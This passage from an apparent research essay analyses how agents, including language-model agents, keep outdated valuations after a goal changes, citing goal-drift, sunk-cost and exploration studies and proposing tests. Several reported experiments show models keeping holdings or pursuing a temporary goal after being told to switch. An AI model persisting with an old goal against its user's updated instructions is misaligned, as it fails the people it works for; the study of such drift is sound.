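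A fresh evaluation would not reveal this error, because without new information the agent would recompute −0.042 and find a gap of zero. An agent that saves the age of its evidence with each valuation can tell when another trial is worthwhile and can treat its cost as an observation cost. Moore and Atkeson's learner has a related safeguard, since it is optimistic about parts of the task it knows little about.

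The typical sign of the hot-stove effect is an option that an agent dropped after a few bad results and never tried again. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language-model agents. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, the agents chose which of two peers to delegate work to. They usually committed to one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one and never reconsidered. A standard algorithm that favours options it has little data on settled mainly on the better peer. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) likewise finds that small, accidental differences became stable preferences.

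The hot-stove effect, which requires a bad early experience with the better option, may not explain these results, because an agent that simply repeated its first choice would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether the agents that settled on the worse peer had first seen the better one fail.

### Errors that survive a reset

The formulas assume that a fresh evaluation starts from the agent's ends, but in practice the agent usually takes shortcuts. To value a spare credit, for example, the agent might multiply the chance that the credit saves a job by the value it has already stored for a finished job.

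Suppose the agent has stored a value of 1.10 for a credit. It now estimates the chance of saving a job at 0.5 and has stored a value of 2.0 for a finished job, so its fresh evaluation returns 1.00. It finds a gap of 0.10 and resets the credit's value to 1.00. But the user now cares less about these jobs, and a finished one is worth only 1.4, so the correct value of a credit is 0.70. The log records a successful correction, yet the agent still overvalues credits by 0.30. This error causes a loss of 0.09 a day, about eleven times the total cost of managing the credits when the gap is visible.

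Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, because the outdated input produces the same error every time.

The problem is worse when two valuations depend on each other. Suppose the agent has signed a contract that is useful mainly because the agent holds a reserve, and holds the reserve mainly because of the contract. Each has a direct benefit of 0.2, plus 0.8 times the value of the other, so each is worth 1.00. If the direct benefit of each then falls to 0.1, each is worth 0.50.

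If the agent re-evaluates the reserve using the stored value of the contract, it gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.00, or 0.90. The gap seems to be 0.10, which is inside the band of 0.157, so the agent doesn't change the valuation. The same thing happens when it re-evaluates the contract. It could repeat both evaluations every day and still overrate the reserve and the contract by 0.50 each. Each evaluation reveals only a fifth of the error, so both values could be about 0.78 too high before either gap reached the edge of the band.

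If changing were free, the agent could reset the two values in turn, and the error would fall below 0.05 after eleven resets. It would do better to value the reserve and the contract together, starting from what the user wants. An experimenter can also use this method to detect the problem from outside. If an agent's log is full of small gaps but its results are poor, the experimenter can delete the old valuations and have the agent evaluate the whole plan again.

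### Holdings from an earlier goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language-model agents give up a means after it has served its purpose. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. In the main version of the test, its overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. It was instructed to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, and later to return to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission shares. When it was due to switch, more than 95 per cent of the portfolio was in shares chosen for profit, and it had ten trading quarters to change course.

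Arike and colleagues measured separately how much the agents kept buying the wrong shares and how much they failed to sell the old ones. The failure to sell was consistently the larger problem, and it grew with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong shares, but it kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs and kept very few old ones, even after a profit phase of 64 quarters, whereas GPT-4o mini did badly after only 16 quarters.

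Haiku's behaviour looks like a stale valuation. It used the right goal for new purchases but did not apply it to the shares it already owned. A switching cost is an unlikely explanation, because the instructions required it to sell them. GPT-4o mini seems to have had a different problem. When it also received messages that favoured profit, it usually described its goal as profit or a mixture of profit and its assigned goal. If it had re-evaluated its old shares then, it would have used the wrong goal and decided to keep them.

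Arike and colleagues looked for a cause by replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, the drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own transcripts, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

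*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. Most recognised when to switch and drifted little. They did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had kept pursuing the temporary goal for ten quarters after it should have switched. After the longer of two temporary phases, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The other models generally invested new money correctly but did not sell the old environmental shares.

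Some of this may come from unclear instructions. In a related experiment, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when the prompt stated that the budget included existing shares, and struggled when it did not. Most models also recovered in a simulated emergency room, where they had to prioritise a queue of patients. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because the task was simpler. Reordering a queue also doesn't require an agent to give up anything it has bought. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

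### Sunk costs or a continued pattern

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a question to research and a record of ten earlier steps that led to a dead end. They compared this with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Eight of nine models were 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points less likely to change strategy after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. The largest effect was in Qwen3-Next, which changed strategy in every trial with no record, in 87 per cent with the irrelevant record and in 23.5 per cent with the dead end.

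The earlier steps did not use up any of the agent's search allowance, so a switching cost is an unlikely explanation. Xiao and Yu also detected no difference when they described the same work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. People escalate most when they feel responsible for the original decision, so this is evidence against a human-like sunk-cost motive. A stale belief that the path was promising, or a tendency to continue whatever is in the record, would fit the behaviour better. In the main comparison, the prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which the agent could reasonably have taken as advice to stay on the same path.

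In a fishing game reported in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), switching has a real cost. The player fills a net with one kind of seafood and loses the contents by changing to another. The study measures how much better switching has to be, compared with the best policy, before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. A score of zero is optimal, and a positive score means persisting too long:

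| Player | Excess persistence | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it abandoned a goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

The best policy already allows for the lost contents, so the switching cost can't explain the excess. The player also saw every offer, so a hidden gap is unlikely. The models may have imitated people, especially Gemini, whose results were close to human ones on every measure. The human data were public, and Gemini may have trained on them. But Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched too early, so training on human data doesn't reliably produce human persistence.

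Bose's study, which found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, provides a better test of imitation because some of its prompts named the experiment. Telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment raised its conformity from zero to 83 per cent, so it was evidently able to act out a famous result. Naming the sunk-cost experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, although people typically show one of about 35 percentage points.

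In Barkett and colleagues' study, o4-mini played an executive and put most of the new money into a failing division. A more likely explanation is that it was imitating how human writers would portray an executive. The prompt gave the executive a divorce and a child's tuition fees to pay, and asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs. But in 500 trials as an adviser, o4-mini never endorsed a manager's plan to reinvest after a bad result.

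### Working out the means afresh

A language model may not keep stored valuations from one step to the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that current models treat each turn as a new problem and reconstruct their objectives from the latest prompt. Such an agent could work out the value of a means from its end at every step, so no valuation would have time to go stale. If the agent with the credits took one step a minute, the correct value would typically move by only 0.0026 between evaluations. At 0.01 each, those evaluations would cost 14.4 a day, so evaluating at every step makes sense only if the evaluations are a nearly free by-product of reasoning the agent does anyway.

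*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It finds that when a language model writes a program, researchers can often read its next sub-goal from its internal activity before the model starts on it. The model maintains the sub-goal while carrying it out and then drops it, so at least on this scale, a means does not persist after it has served its purpose.

But the model also reads its own transcript. If it concluded earlier that a reserve is worth having, it may reuse that conclusion instead of deriving it again, so the error persists through the transcript. This would explain why Menon and colleagues' models did well on their own but inherited errors from a weaker agent's record. Arike and colleagues saw a hint of this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which bought some of the wrong shares only when it continued a transcript by GPT-4o mini.

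An experimenter could test this by changing the user's goal and leaving the old conclusion about the reserve in the transcript. An agent that recalculates the value should drop the reserve at once. If it keeps the reserve but drops it after the experimenter deletes only that conclusion, the transcript was acting as the cache.
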